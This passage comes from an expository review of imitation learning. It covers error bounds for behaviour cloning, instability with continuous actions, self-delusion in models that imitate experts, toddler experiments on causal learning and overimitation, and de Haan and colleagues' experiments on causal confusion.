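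This is compatible with the T²ε bound. Suppose a clone's runs last 100 steps, and in 1% of them it departs from the expert at a single step. Its error rate per step is then 0.0001, so T²ε is 1, which is 1% of the highest possible cost. Longer demonstrations contain more examples, which can reduce the error per step fast enough to offset the longer task.

The result holds only if the set Π includes the expert's own policy, the total score has a fixed range however long the task is, and the same rule applies at every step. Learning a separate rule for each step would make log |Π| grow with the number of steps. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), even algorithms that query the expert cannot improve on the worst-case rate under these conditions. The paper also cites a 2020 proof that in small worlds where the learner treats each state separately, quadratic growth is unavoidable in the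 worst case, with or without queries. The guarantee covers only the environment in which the expert made the recordings, so it does not help a clone that faces a new wind or a new grill.

The penalty can return if no available policy matches the expert's, for instance because the robot has fewer sensors than the human. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that training with the log loss can then multiply the unavoidable error by the number of steps. If the best available policy has a D² of 0.0001 and the task has 1,000 steps, the trained policy's D² can be on the order of 0.1. The recordings contain enough information to prevent this, but the method that works in general takes too much computation to be practical.

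That method is also guaranteed only to come close to the available policy whose runs most resemble the expert's. If even that policy behaves very differently from the expert, the guarantee is of little use. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that a learner that cannot avoid some mistakes has to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious.

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert who takes a random wrong action with probability η at each step, and a learner that tries to match what the expert would achieve without these mistakes. They prove that if the learner only has recordings, the number of demonstrations it needs may grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if it knows how often the mistakes occur and what they look like. With η = 0.05, only about 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations contain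 no mistake, and a mistake changes everything recorded after it. If the learner can ask the same expert what to do in the states the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds it needs grows only with the square of the task's length.

They tested this on language models using on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model shows what it would have written at each point. One task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7. Their version of distillation did much better than cloning when they corrupted the teacher's output 20% of the time, and about as well as cloning when the teacher was clean.

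### Continuous actions

The results of Foster and colleagues suit choices such as words or chess moves, where a clone can pick exactly the expert's action. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that when the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, a learner can get ever closer to the expert's choice and still miss it with probability 1. If every miss counts as a mistake, then ε = 1 and the earlier bounds give no useful guarantee. Measuring error by the size of the miss avoids this problem, but small misses can grow as the learner keeps acting.

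A simplified version of their argument has one dimension. Let x be a robot's distance from its intended path and u the correction it applies, with

x_{t+1} = 1.1 ξ x_t + u_t

where ξ is either +1 or −1 and the learner does not know which. The expert never leaves the path, so the recordings show only x = 0 and u = 0 and fit both values of ξ equally well. Suppose the clone applies a correction of kx. Each step then multiplies its deviation by k + 1.1 if ξ is +1, and by k − 1.1 if ξ is −1. Whatever k is, at least one of these factors has a size of 1.1 or more. In that case, a deviation of one millimetre grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

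The learner doesn't know what a deviation causes, and it can't find out from the recordings, just as one can't distinguish the chain from the fork using barometer readings. A policy with memory could solve this particular problem by using its own mistake as an experiment. It could compare two successive deviations to work out ξ, then cancel the error.

The main theorem concerns systems that look much safer. Disturbances die out exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The learner does not know the system's dynamics and must return a "simple" policy, meaning a smooth function of the present state plus random noise of a fixed kind. In the worst case, the policy's error in use is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number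 of steps (1.05^H is about 131 for H = 100). The proof uses two systems whose recordings look identical. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but any simple policy that copies the expert closely on the recorded states makes one of them unstable.

If the system may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2^H, again up to a ceiling. If the system has enough dimensions, this holds for every method that learns only from the expert's runs, including those that produce policies with memory.

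In a simulation of the difficult stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that the clone's error when acting rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than all the learned policies because the system corrected itself when left alone. They also proved that ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert stabilizes the system and the recorded states are spread widely enough, because the learner then has examples of what to do after a deviation.

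Engineers can collect such examples without repeated queries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses adding small random disturbances to the expert's actions during recording. The recordings then show how the expert corrects the kinds of deviation that would otherwise grow. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from the disturbances. The disturbances are in effect small randomized experiments, and the learner can benefit from them without acting.

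They also explain why action chunking helps. A policy with action chunking predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. If the system is stable by itself, errors shrink during each chunk instead of feeding back into the next decision. Many robot arms meet this condition because a low-level controller keeps the arm close to the commanded position.

### Self-delusion

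A model can also go wrong after learning the expert's behaviour perfectly if the expert knew something the recordings omit. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations* and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. The recordings show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

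A model trained on these recordings learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and always finds the prize. As a prediction of the expert, this is flawless. Now the model has to choose. It samples an action from its prediction, and box 1 comes up. If it conditions on this action as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2. An expert's choice is good evidence of where the prize is because the expert used knowledge of its location to choose. The model's choice was a coin toss, so the correct probability is still 0.5.

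The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention. The prize's location is a confounder here, because it affects both the expert's choice and what the opened box contains. Writing do(opens 1) removes the arrow from the location to the choice, so the choice no longer provides evidence about the location:

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½

This calculation needs the causal graph. The recordings could be the same if opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, but the right answer would then be 1.

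The repair matters when the model has to learn from the results of its actions, though its first guess still wins only half the time. Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert choosing among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that doesn't know which machine is best tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But if the imitator counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, because the expert would be much more likely to choose machine 3 if it were the best.

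In two of the three simulated runs with this mistake, the imitator settled on a wrong machine. In one of them, it played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best and machine 3 paid out only five times. In all three runs where the imitator treated past actions as interventions, it tried several machines and ended up playing mostly the best one.

The same issue arises for a language model in conversation, where the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. If a fast-food assistant makes up the claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu and then conditions on that claim as if an informed employee had written it, it treats its own invention as evidence about the menu.

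### Why the repair needs an expert to query

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that builds the repair into the model. The trainer tells the expert, but not the model, where the prize is. The model predicts the expert's action and samples its own action from that prediction. The expert then reveals the right action, and the less probability the model gave that action, the larger its penalty. The task continues from the model's action, and the model also learns to predict what it will observe. Because the model chose without knowing where the prize was, its past choices in the training data contain no information about the location. It therefore learns to infer the location only from the results of its choices. If it could try again after finding a frog in box 1, it would learn to open box 2.

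Recordings cannot replace the expert here. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model picks box 2 in training, the recording does not show what would have happened next. A recording that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because in that one the prize was in box 2. Collecting more recordings would not help either, because no recording contains a frog. Learning from recordings alone would require assumptions about the hidden variable, and Ortega and colleagues left open how to build these into the training.

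The method resembles DAgger, since in both, the expert supplies the right action in situations the learner created. But DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks as the clone becomes more accurate, whereas self-delusion persists even in a perfect predictor with unlimited data. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) recommends training first on recordings, from which a model can learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language, and then removing the delusion with a smaller amount of online training.

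The problem disappears if there is no hidden confounder. If a label on each box shows its contents, the model can read the labels and choose as the expert would. Once the model knows the contents, the choice provides no further evidence about them, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction. Observations that reveal most of what the expert knew can have nearly the same effect.

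The problem also disappears if the expert starts with no information that the learner lacks. In Lampinen and colleagues' work, the expert tests every variable in turn and bases each action on information that the demonstration contains. A model that copies this expert can condition on its own past tests without wrongly treating its choice of tests as evidence about hidden facts.

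## Experiments with children who watch others act

Children learn to use taps, keys and remote controls partly by watching other people, and psychologists have tested what children can work out about cause and effect just by watching. Many of the experiments concern the difference between expecting an event and knowing how to cause it. In 1997 the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call illustrated this difference with an imaginary ape that sees the wind shake a branch until the fruit falls. The ape might learn to expect fruit whenever the branch moves, but Tomasello and Call thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape itself then shook the branch.

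### Predicting an effect and trying to produce it

In *Just do it?*, Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010) gave a similar problem to 18 toddlers, two years old on average, and 18 preschoolers, nearly four on average. Each child watched a stage on which a block slid, apparently by itself, into a second block, the base. An orange wire ran from the base to a toy airplane, which lit up and spun as soon as the blocks touched. After four repetitions, the block hit the base but the plane stayed still. In each age group, 16 of the 18 children looked at the plane anyway, so they had learned what to expect.

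An experimenter then handed over the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Within a minute, 10 of the 16 preschoolers who had predicted the effect pushed the block into the base. None of the 16 toddlers did, though they slid the block about and banged it. If a child did not act, the experimenter moved the block most of the way and handed it back. Fourteen toddlers then completed the movement, but none looked up to see whether the plane would start. Bonawitz and colleagues used this look as their main measure, because a child may push a block without expecting anything to happen.

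The experiments also varied what toddlers saw and heard. The table's last column shows how many children looked at the plane after moving the block, whether or not they had needed a prompt.

| What the children saw or heard | Moved the block unprompted | Looked for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Block moved by itself (preschoolers) | 10 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Block moved by itself (toddlers) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 14 |
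| Experimenter's hand moved the block | 12 of 18 | 13 of 16 |
| Hand moved the block only on the last trial, when the plane stayed off | 8 of 18 | 9 of 16 |
| Plane plugged straight into the base, with no wire | 10 of 18 | 11 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you make it go?" | 12 of 18 | 8 of 16 |
| "The block can make it go", then "Can you turn on the toy?" | 9 of 18 | 10 of 16 |
| "See the block? Here it goes!" | 6 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

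The toddlers who saw a hand move the block only once never saw a person start the plane. About half of them still expected their own push to work. Those who did had apparently combined what they learned from the self-moving block with a guess about the person's goal.

Neutral remarks about the block got six toddlers to push it, but only one of them looked for the effect. The remarks seem to have drawn attention to the block without suggesting that it did anything. Causal wording did suggest this, and it worked even when the experimenter changed the verb.

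Simpler explanations for the toddlers' failure fit the results poorly. When the experimenters left out the trial on which the plane failed to start, still only 1 of 15 toddlers acted unprompted. The toddlers were not bored by the plane either, since all of them used the block to start it repeatedly once the experimenters showed them afterwards how to do so. Bonawitz and colleagues ran the experiments separately and did not assign children at random across them, so small differences between rows mean little, but the difference between 0 of 14 and 13 of 16 is too large to dismiss for that reason.

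The toddlers who did nothing had not drawn a false conclusion, however, because the block had no effect. A hidden assistant was the confounder, moving the block with a lever and starting the plane with a button. Adults who saw the display believed that the block worked. Nobody could have told from watching alone whether it did, but anyone who suspected so could have tested the idea by pushing the block, as most of the preschoolers did and the toddlers did not.

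### Difficulty acting or difficulty seeing a cause

The toddlers may have recognized a possible cause but found it hard to plan the action. Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this with a task that required only looking. The block went behind a screen that hid where it would meet the base. The plane either started or stayed still, and the experimenter removed the screen to show the block touching the base or stopping short of it. A child who thinks that contact starts the plane should be surprised if the plane spins when the block has stopped short, or stays still when the block is touching the base.

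Toddlers looked longer at these surprising scenes only if the block had come onto the stage already moving, not if it had started from rest in full view. This seems to be because they assumed that somebody had pushed the block that entered in motion. In a further experiment, when the experimenter revealed a hand behind the barrier where the block had begun, toddlers looked at the hand for about 10 seconds if the block had emerged in motion and nearly 18 seconds if it had started in view. Saying "The block can make it go" also made toddlers sensitive to contact when the block started by itself, while "Here's my block" did not. Trouble with planning an action cannot explain these results, because the children only watched.

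Two-year-olds may sometimes see causes even where no person acts. In *Giving the Giggles*, Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) repeated the original task with a self-moving block, and 7 of 18 toddlers pushed it unprompted. Only 5 of the 15 who completed the movement looked at the plane, so the gap between prediction and action was smaller but remained. When the blocks' contact made a puppet laugh instead of making a plane spin, 11 of 15 toddlers acted unprompted and all 15 looked at the puppet afterwards.

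The puppet's appeal does not explain this. In a version where a laughing puppet greeted the child before each trial but the effect was still the spinning plane, 6 of 15 looked. In another, the effect was the puppet's laugh, but the puppet wore a blindfold and sat behind a wall, so it could not have noticed the block. Only 5 of 15 looked. Toddlers can therefore go from watching an object move by itself to acting on it, provided they find it plausible that the cause could reach the effect. A person or puppet can react to something at a distance, but a two-year-old may not see a wire that shows no change as a connection.

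That would explain why plugging the plane into the base helped. It also fits a 2004 experiment by Thompson and Russell, cited by Bonawitz and colleagues. In that experiment, 14-month-olds saw a cloth move by itself and carry a toy away, then pushed the cloth themselves. Two-year-olds already seem to make assumptions that let them infer the effects of actions from observations, but those assumptions allow for fewer kinds of cause than four-year-olds' do.

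### Choosing the better of two causes

A child who pushes a block after seeing someone else push it could still be just copying. Meltzoff, Waismeyer and Gopnik (2012) therefore had an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. According to the summary in *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, by Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik, two-year-olds chose the object that worked and looked towards the effect before it happened. The adult had not used causal language to describe the events, and the children had not handled the objects.

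The later paper made the task harder by having both objects work only some of the time. An adult placed a red cylinder or a blue hemisphere on a box, which always lit up and made a sound. Sometimes a machine 30 centimetres away also released a marble, which the toddlers wanted. One object released a marble on four of six attempts and the other on two of six. When the toddlers were given one chance to choose an object and place it on the box, 23 of 32 chose the more effective one, compared with about 16 expected from guessing.

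The first group could have chosen by counting marbles, so a second group of 32 toddlers saw each object release four. The better object took 6 attempts and the worse one took 12, and 22 of the toddlers chose the better object. The researchers varied which object came first and whether a run began or ended with a success, so a child could not find the better object from those cues.

Behavioural cloning would have failed this second test. The adult used the worse object twice as often as the better one, so a model that copied the adult's choices would pick the worse object two thirds of the time. The toddlers must have used the outcomes. The success rates of two thirds and one third were also fair estimates of what would happen if the child placed the objects on the box, because a fixed schedule determined which object the adult used.

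The toddlers could have chosen correctly without working out these rates. The better object failed twice and the worse one eight times, so they could have just avoided the object with more failures. Waismeyer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but point to earlier evidence that younger infants can use proportions in non-causal tasks. In the later *Learning to make things happen*, Waismeyer and Meltzoff (2017) found that infants could also learn by watching one person affect another, and that effects that occurred only sometimes were the hardest to learn.

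### Looking for a hidden cause

Children sometimes see an effect without seeing its cause. Muentener and Schulz (2014), in *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, showed two-year-olds a box with a blue light on the front. For half of the children, an experimenter touched the box just before the light flashed, while for the others it flashed with no visible cause. A rod ran from the box to a red button, but no child ever saw the button and the light work together.

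In one version, the experimenter touched the box either just before or just after the flash, and pressed the button while a screen hid the light. She then asked the child to make the light turn on. 13 of 16 toddlers touched the button first if the flash had come before her touch, compared with 6 of 16 if it had come after. When nobody had pressed the button or mentioned the light beforehand, 13 of 16 pressed the button within half a minute of play after an unexplained flash, compared with 6 of 16 after an explained one.

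A related experiment measured where children looked when the experimenter pressed the button. Of the 16 who had seen an unexplained flash, 11 looked towards the light, compared with 4 of 16 who had seen her touch seem to cause the flash and 2 of 16 who had never seen the light flash. The evidence was weaker when the researchers replaced the button with an unrelated toy. Nine of the 16 children who had seen an unexplained flash did not play at all. The seven who did spent 98% of their playing time on the light box, compared with 65% in the other group.

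These toddlers looked for a cause that the demonstration had left out, which a learner must be able to do to suspect a confounder. However, their prior knowledge of buttons and lights helped them. Muentener and Schulz say toddlers have the strongest reason to expect a cause with such devices. They add that the children may have seen the button only as a way to turn on the light in future, without concluding that it had caused the flash they saw.

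### Treating a deliberate act as an intervention

In these experiments, a person's touch made toddlers more willing to try the action themselves and less inclined to look for another cause. Both effects make sense if children treat a deliberate act as an intervention. Someone who decides to push a block usually does so for reasons that have no separate influence on the plane, so if the plane starts after each push, the push is the most likely cause. But when a block moves by itself, whatever moved it may also have started the plane.

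The assumption can be wrong. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a researcher who, as a child, dropped a vase just before a citywide power cut and worried that she had caused the outage. Their experiment also exploited the assumption, because the experimenter only rested a hand on a block while a hidden assistant moved it.

Repetition would protect a child from the vase mistake, but not from being misled by an expert who acts on hidden information. If a child watched a doctor treat mainly severely ill patients and took each treatment as an intervention, the child would conclude that the treatment does harm. None of these experiments included a demonstrator whose choices depended on a hidden cause of the effect, so they do not show whether toddlers can tell a confounded demonstration from an unconfounded one.

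### Copying actions that do nothing

The belief that people act for a reason may also explain why children copy unnecessary actions. When Horner and Whiten (2005) showed three- and four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box, the children copied even the steps that visibly did nothing to release it. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (Schleihauf and Hoehl, 2021) reviews later research, which has found this behaviour, now called overimitation, in adults and in several cultures. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the steps they identify as irrelevant.

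A child who overimitates may be wrong about what the demonstrated action achieved, whereas causal confusion in an imitation-trained model is an error about what prompted the expert's action.

Lyons and colleagues (2007), who introduced the term overimitation, argued that a child who sees an adult do something on purpose automatically encodes the action as causally necessary, even when it isn't, and copies it without much thought. This would explain why children copy needless steps even under time pressure. It would also explain why they keep doing so when they are alone and believe the experiment is over, as *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* (Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues, 2021) points out.

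A milder version, known as "copy first, refine second", is that copying every step is a good bet, because a useless tap on a box takes a second, while leaving out a step whose purpose is hard to see, such as letting dough rise, can ruin the result. The child can drop unnecessary steps later, but can identify them only by getting better evidence or trying without them.

### Using statistics and teaching cues

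The evidence children see affects which actions they copy. *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes* (Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment, first published in 2011, in which preschoolers watched an adult who claimed not to know how a toy worked. She tried five sequences of three actions, some of which made the toy play music. For one group, the successful sequence was always the same, such as knock, shake, pull. For another group, the successful sequences all ended with shake, pull but began with a knock, a squish or a roll.

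One short cause explains every success in the varied group if shaking and pulling are enough, whereas the toy must have several different causes if all three actions are needed. Children who had always seen the same successful sequence almost all copied three actions. In the varied group, some children only shook and pulled, although they had never seen anyone do just that and copying all three actions would also have worked. The variation gave them information they could otherwise have got only by leaving out a step themselves. The doctor's inconsistency in the patient table helped in the same way, by showing what happened to severe patients who went untreated.

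The researchers compared the children's choices with a Bayesian model, which calculates how probable each explanation is given the evidence. The version that best matched the choices gave more weight to explanations with fewer distinct causes. It was also biased towards copying the adult's complete sequence, perhaps because children expect adults not to waste effort.

In a follow-up, the adult said that she knew how the toy worked and would show the children. She then performed the same varied sequences, and almost every child copied three actions. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a child thinks there is a 50% chance that the opening action is necessary. A teacher who knew it was necessary would always include it, and one who knew it was unnecessary might include it one time in ten. Seeing the teacher include it then raises the probability that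 it is necessary from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. An adult who knows nothing about the toy would be equally likely to include the action whether or not it was necessary, so the probability stays at 50%.

The right conclusion depends on what the demonstrator knew, even if her movements look the same. The preschoolers had been told what she knew, but a film of an expert at work usually doesn't include that information. But a child might also copy a teacher's every move because she is a teacher, whatever the child believes about the toy.

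### Social reasons for copying

Several accounts of overimitation start from this kind of motive. According to the affiliative account, children copy needless actions to be like the demonstrator or to get on with them. In an experiment reported in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz, 2025), four- and five-year-olds saw an efficient and an inefficient way to open a box. They tended to use the efficient way when left alone, so they evidently knew that the extra steps were unnecessary, but they were more likely to use the inefficient way if the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room.

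According to the normative account, children think the extra steps are part of how the task is supposed to be done. They copy more needless actions when an adult describes the actions as a convention than when the adult describes them as a way to get something. A related proposal distinguishes an "instrumental stance", in which a child looks for a physical reason for an action, from a "ritual stance", in which the child looks for a cultural one. Repetition and the lack of any visible purpose encourage the ritual stance. People can follow a convention, such as clinking glasses before drinking, without misunderstanding its physical effects.

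Studies regularly find that children copy needless actions far more often when the actions touch the reward box than when they don't. Social motives alone don't easily explain this, because a child who wanted only to please the adult or follow a rule should copy a clap as readily as a button push.

### Tests between the explanations

Schleihauf and Hoehl proposed that both kinds of explanation are right in different circumstances. Children copy an action, such as pressing a button on the box, quickly and without reflection if it looks like it might work. They deliberate if it obviously cannot work, or once they learn another way to get the reward, and social motives matter only then. To test this, they had five-year-olds watch one adult tear up another's picture while a third adult comforted the victim. If children copy without reflection at first, they should copy the unkind adult as readily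 as the kind one.

The children then had to get a marble out of a transparent box with a magnetic rod. One of the two adults demonstrated four needless actions before using the rod, and then the child had a turn alone. Next, the other adult used the rod straight away, and the child had another turn alone. A separate group of 28 children had a turn without any demonstration. The table combines the two groups that saw demonstrations, 61 children in all.

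| Needless action | No demonstration | After the inefficient way | After the efficient way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clap | 0 of 28 (0%) | 10 of 61 (16%) | 7 of 61 (11%) |
| Tap the rod on the palm | 0 of 28 (0%) | 23 of 61 (38%) | 9 of 61 (15%) |
| Push the lever on the box | 14 of 28 (50%) | 35 of 61 (57%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
| Press the button on the box | 3 of 28 (11%) | 45 of 61 (74%) | 29 of 61 (48%) |

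Half of the children who saw no demonstration pushed the lever anyway, which is why that comparison group matters. The button gives the clearest evidence of copying. Nearly half of the children still pressed it after seeing the marble come out without it, which is hard to explain if they copied only because they thought it was necessary.

At first, children performed an average of 2.1 of the four needless actions after watching the kind adult and 1.6 after watching the unkind one. The theory predicted no difference at this stage, and the difference was not statistically significant, but with about 30 children in each group the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The theory also predicted that the adults' behaviour would matter once children had seen the efficient way. After seeing it, children who had watched the kind adult still performed more needless actions than the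 group without a demonstration, while those who had watched the unkind adult did not. But the kind and unkind groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence for the social half of the theory.

Other results favour the explanation that children copy needless actions because they mistake them for necessary ones. Frick and colleagues gave 131 nine- and ten-year-olds a bottle with a small bucket inside. The children could lift the bucket out by bending a pipe-cleaner into a hook, and 69% succeeded on their first attempt. They then watched a video of an adult performing one needless action and one useful one. In some videos, the adult made a useless loop at one end of the pipe-cleaner and a hook at the other. In the rest, the adult laid a string around the bottle and then made the hook. Children copied the needless action more often if it involved the same tool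 as the useful one, and if they had failed at their first attempt. Whether the adult smiled at the end made no difference.

This fits the idea that children copy more when they are less sure what works. But the two needless actions differed in more than the choice of tool, and a child already bending a pipe-cleaner may find a loop easier to add than a circle of string. The researchers also could not assign children to succeed or fail at the first attempt, so those who failed may have differed in other ways.

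Rizvanović and colleagues tested a prediction of the normative account with 101 children aged three to six. They reasoned that children should be more inclined to see a needless action as a shared convention, and copy it, when two people perform it together. Children copied at similar rates whether one person or two had demonstrated, and whether or not the action required coordination. This does not support the idea that acting together makes an action look more conventional, but it does not refute the normative account either, since the solo demonstrations may already have looked conventional.

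Children probably copy useless steps both because they mistake them for causes and because they want to do things the accepted way, and the balance between these reasons varies with the task. An experimenter therefore cannot infer from copying alone what a child believes about the box. The same problem arises with a robot that reproduces every step of a demonstration.

### What children have already learned by acting

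The toddlers in these experiments were not learning from demonstrations alone. Liu (2019) notes that babies begin to reach for and pick up objects at about four to five months and to manipulate them at about six to eight. By the age of two, a child has spent well over a year pushing, dropping and pressing things and seeing what happens. The experimenters could prevent practice with the test objects, but they could not remove this earlier experience. Waismeyer and colleagues added to it by having each toddler put two warm-up objects on the box before the test, which taught the toddlers that their own actions could have effects at a distance.

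Children's own experience of acting may be what makes demonstrations useful to them. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that young infants learn little by pure observation and that their own movements are critical. *Infants' causal learning* (Meltzoff, 2007) contrasts this view with theories in which observation and intervention both supply evidence about causes. If Piaget was right, a toddler may understand the hand on the block because they have pushed many things themselves. Muentener and Schulz leave open whether children are born expecting events to have causes or acquire that expectation over their first two years, partly by causing events themselves.

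Studies that directly compare watching with doing in infancy have mixed results. In *Shifting goals*, infants either practised actions in which one step serves a later goal or watched a matched set of such actions. Practice helped infants understand other people's actions, but watching did not, even though the infants who watched saw more well-formed examples than their partners produced. *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* reports that before about 18 months, babies do not learn to use a tool by watching a standard demonstration. They may not understand what the demonstrator wants, or may need to see the action repeatedly over several weeks. However, the paper concludes that watching may matter more than manual practice for discovering what a rake can do.

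A network trained only on recordings has no such history. To treat a hand's movement differently from that of a block sliding by itself, it has to get the distinction from its data or its designers. It may have the advantage in other respects. The toddlers chose between two objects after 12 or 18 short events, while a network can train on millions. A network that learns from text is also trained on a lot of causal language like the sentence that helped the toddlers with the block.

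No group of children is exactly comparable to a network trained only on demonstrations. The closest would be infants who cannot yet grasp anything, but even they have begun to experiment. Bonawitz and colleagues cite evidence that babies learn early in infancy what their own movements cause.

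## Controlled experiments on imitation learning

Researchers can control a network's training far more closely than a child's experience. They can train two copies of a network on the same demonstrations, give one an extra input, and measure its effect. Several groups have used such experiments to study what an imitating network learns about the causes of the expert's actions.

### The brake light

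De Haan and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which two networks of the same design learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Both train on the same video, but one network's view of the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, is masked. Both networks predict the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only if the brake light is already on. The second network relies on an effect of braking as if it were the cause, an error called causal confusion.

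Their causal diagram shows why the light predicts braking. At each moment, the previous state and action influence what the driver sees. Earlier braking has switched on the light, and the pedestrian who prompted it is usually still in the road, so the driver keeps braking. The past is therefore a confounder that makes the light and the present braking vary together. This correlation does no harm while the driver is in control, but once the clone is driving, its own actions switch the light on and off, and the light no longer indicates that anyone is in the road.

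Held-out recordings may not expose the mistake. Suppose that in a recording of 1,000 frames, the driver stops ten times for pedestrians, braking for ten frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 wrong frames, so the rule predicts the driver's action 98% of the time. A network that braked for pedestrians but misjudged 5% of the frames would score only 95%. But a car that follows the rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

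### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error for a numerical reward.

In the "confounded" version of each task, the clone's input included the previous action. The action appeared as an extra number among the inputs for MountainCar and Hopper, and as a small digit on the screen for the games. In the "original" version, random noise replaced the number and the screen had no digit. The demonstrations and network design were otherwise the same.

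All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When run in the environment, clones given the original inputs scored closer to the expert as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones that were also given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clone that was shown the digit predicted held-out actions better than the one that wasn't but played worse, so choosing between them on recordings alone would have meant picking the worse player.

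The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, a model can predict how the expert would respond to every intervention on the inputs only if it has identified which inputs cause the expert's action. Someone who switched the brake light on and off while watching the driver would soon see that the light does not affect what the driver does, but ordinary recordings contain no such test.

### Finding the right inputs

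The proposed remedy first trains a policy for every possible subset of the inputs, then uses interventions to choose among them. It works as follows:

1. For each training example, blank out a random subset of the inputs. Tell the network which inputs are missing, so that a single network learns a policy for every subset.
2. Pick a subset, let its policy act for a whole episode, and record the total reward.
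3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from which inputs the policy could see.
4. Pick the next subset at random, favouring those with a high predicted reward. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the subset that the regression rates best.

The regression makes the search practical. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, but the regression estimates only one weight per input, plus a constant. This assumes that the inputs' contributions simply add up.

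When an expert is available, the learner can ask questions instead of collecting rewards. It runs a mixture of the policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then chooses the subset whose policy best matches the answers. In both versions, the first step uses only recordings, but choosing the subset depends on active learning.

On MountainCar and Hopper, running policies identified the correct inputs and nearly closed the gap to the original version within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy by letting it act until a second network can't tell its behaviour from the expert's, took about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. The extra input did not significantly affect GAIL's learning, presumably because GAIL evaluates a policy by running it, which quickly reveals whether the policy is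 following the previous action.

Querying the expert also identified the correct inputs on both tasks, though the final rewards were lower than when the learner ran policies. DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner reaches, needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The new method needed far fewer because it used the expert's answers only to identify which inputs mattered, whereas DAgger used them to train the whole policy.

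Expert queries did not work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that this is because agreement with the expert does not reliably predict reward. In Pong, for example, a policy could match the expert while the ball is far away and still miss it when it arrives. Running policies helped on all three games, and on Pong and UpNDown the resulting policies performed as well as clones trained without the digit.

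The games raised another difficulty because an image is not already divided into separate variables. The researchers first trained a network to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, using a penalty that favors a disentangled representation, in which each number describes a separate aspect of the scene. The compression reduced performance somewhat, but in Pong the numbers that the method rejected mostly described the digit, while those it kept described the ball and paddles.

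One experiment tested whether it matters that the inputs are separate by mixing MountainCar's three inputs, so that each could contain some information about the previous action. After 30 episodes of running policies, the reward was −145 with mixed inputs and −137 with separate ones, where closer to zero is better. After 20 expert queries, it was −165 with mixed inputs and −140 with separate ones. Dropping a mixed input removes useful information along with the information about the previous action, so no subset of the mixed inputs is right.

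### Why statistics on the recordings failed

Analysing the recordings would be an easier way to find the causes. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causal graphs from observational data, looks for variables that become independent once others are known. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, this means testing whether an input helps predict the expert's action when the previous state and action are already known.

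On MountainCar, the two inputs that caused the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, and the previous action shared 0.65. Conditioning on the previous state and action reduced these figures to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits. The algorithm would therefore classify none of the three as a cause.

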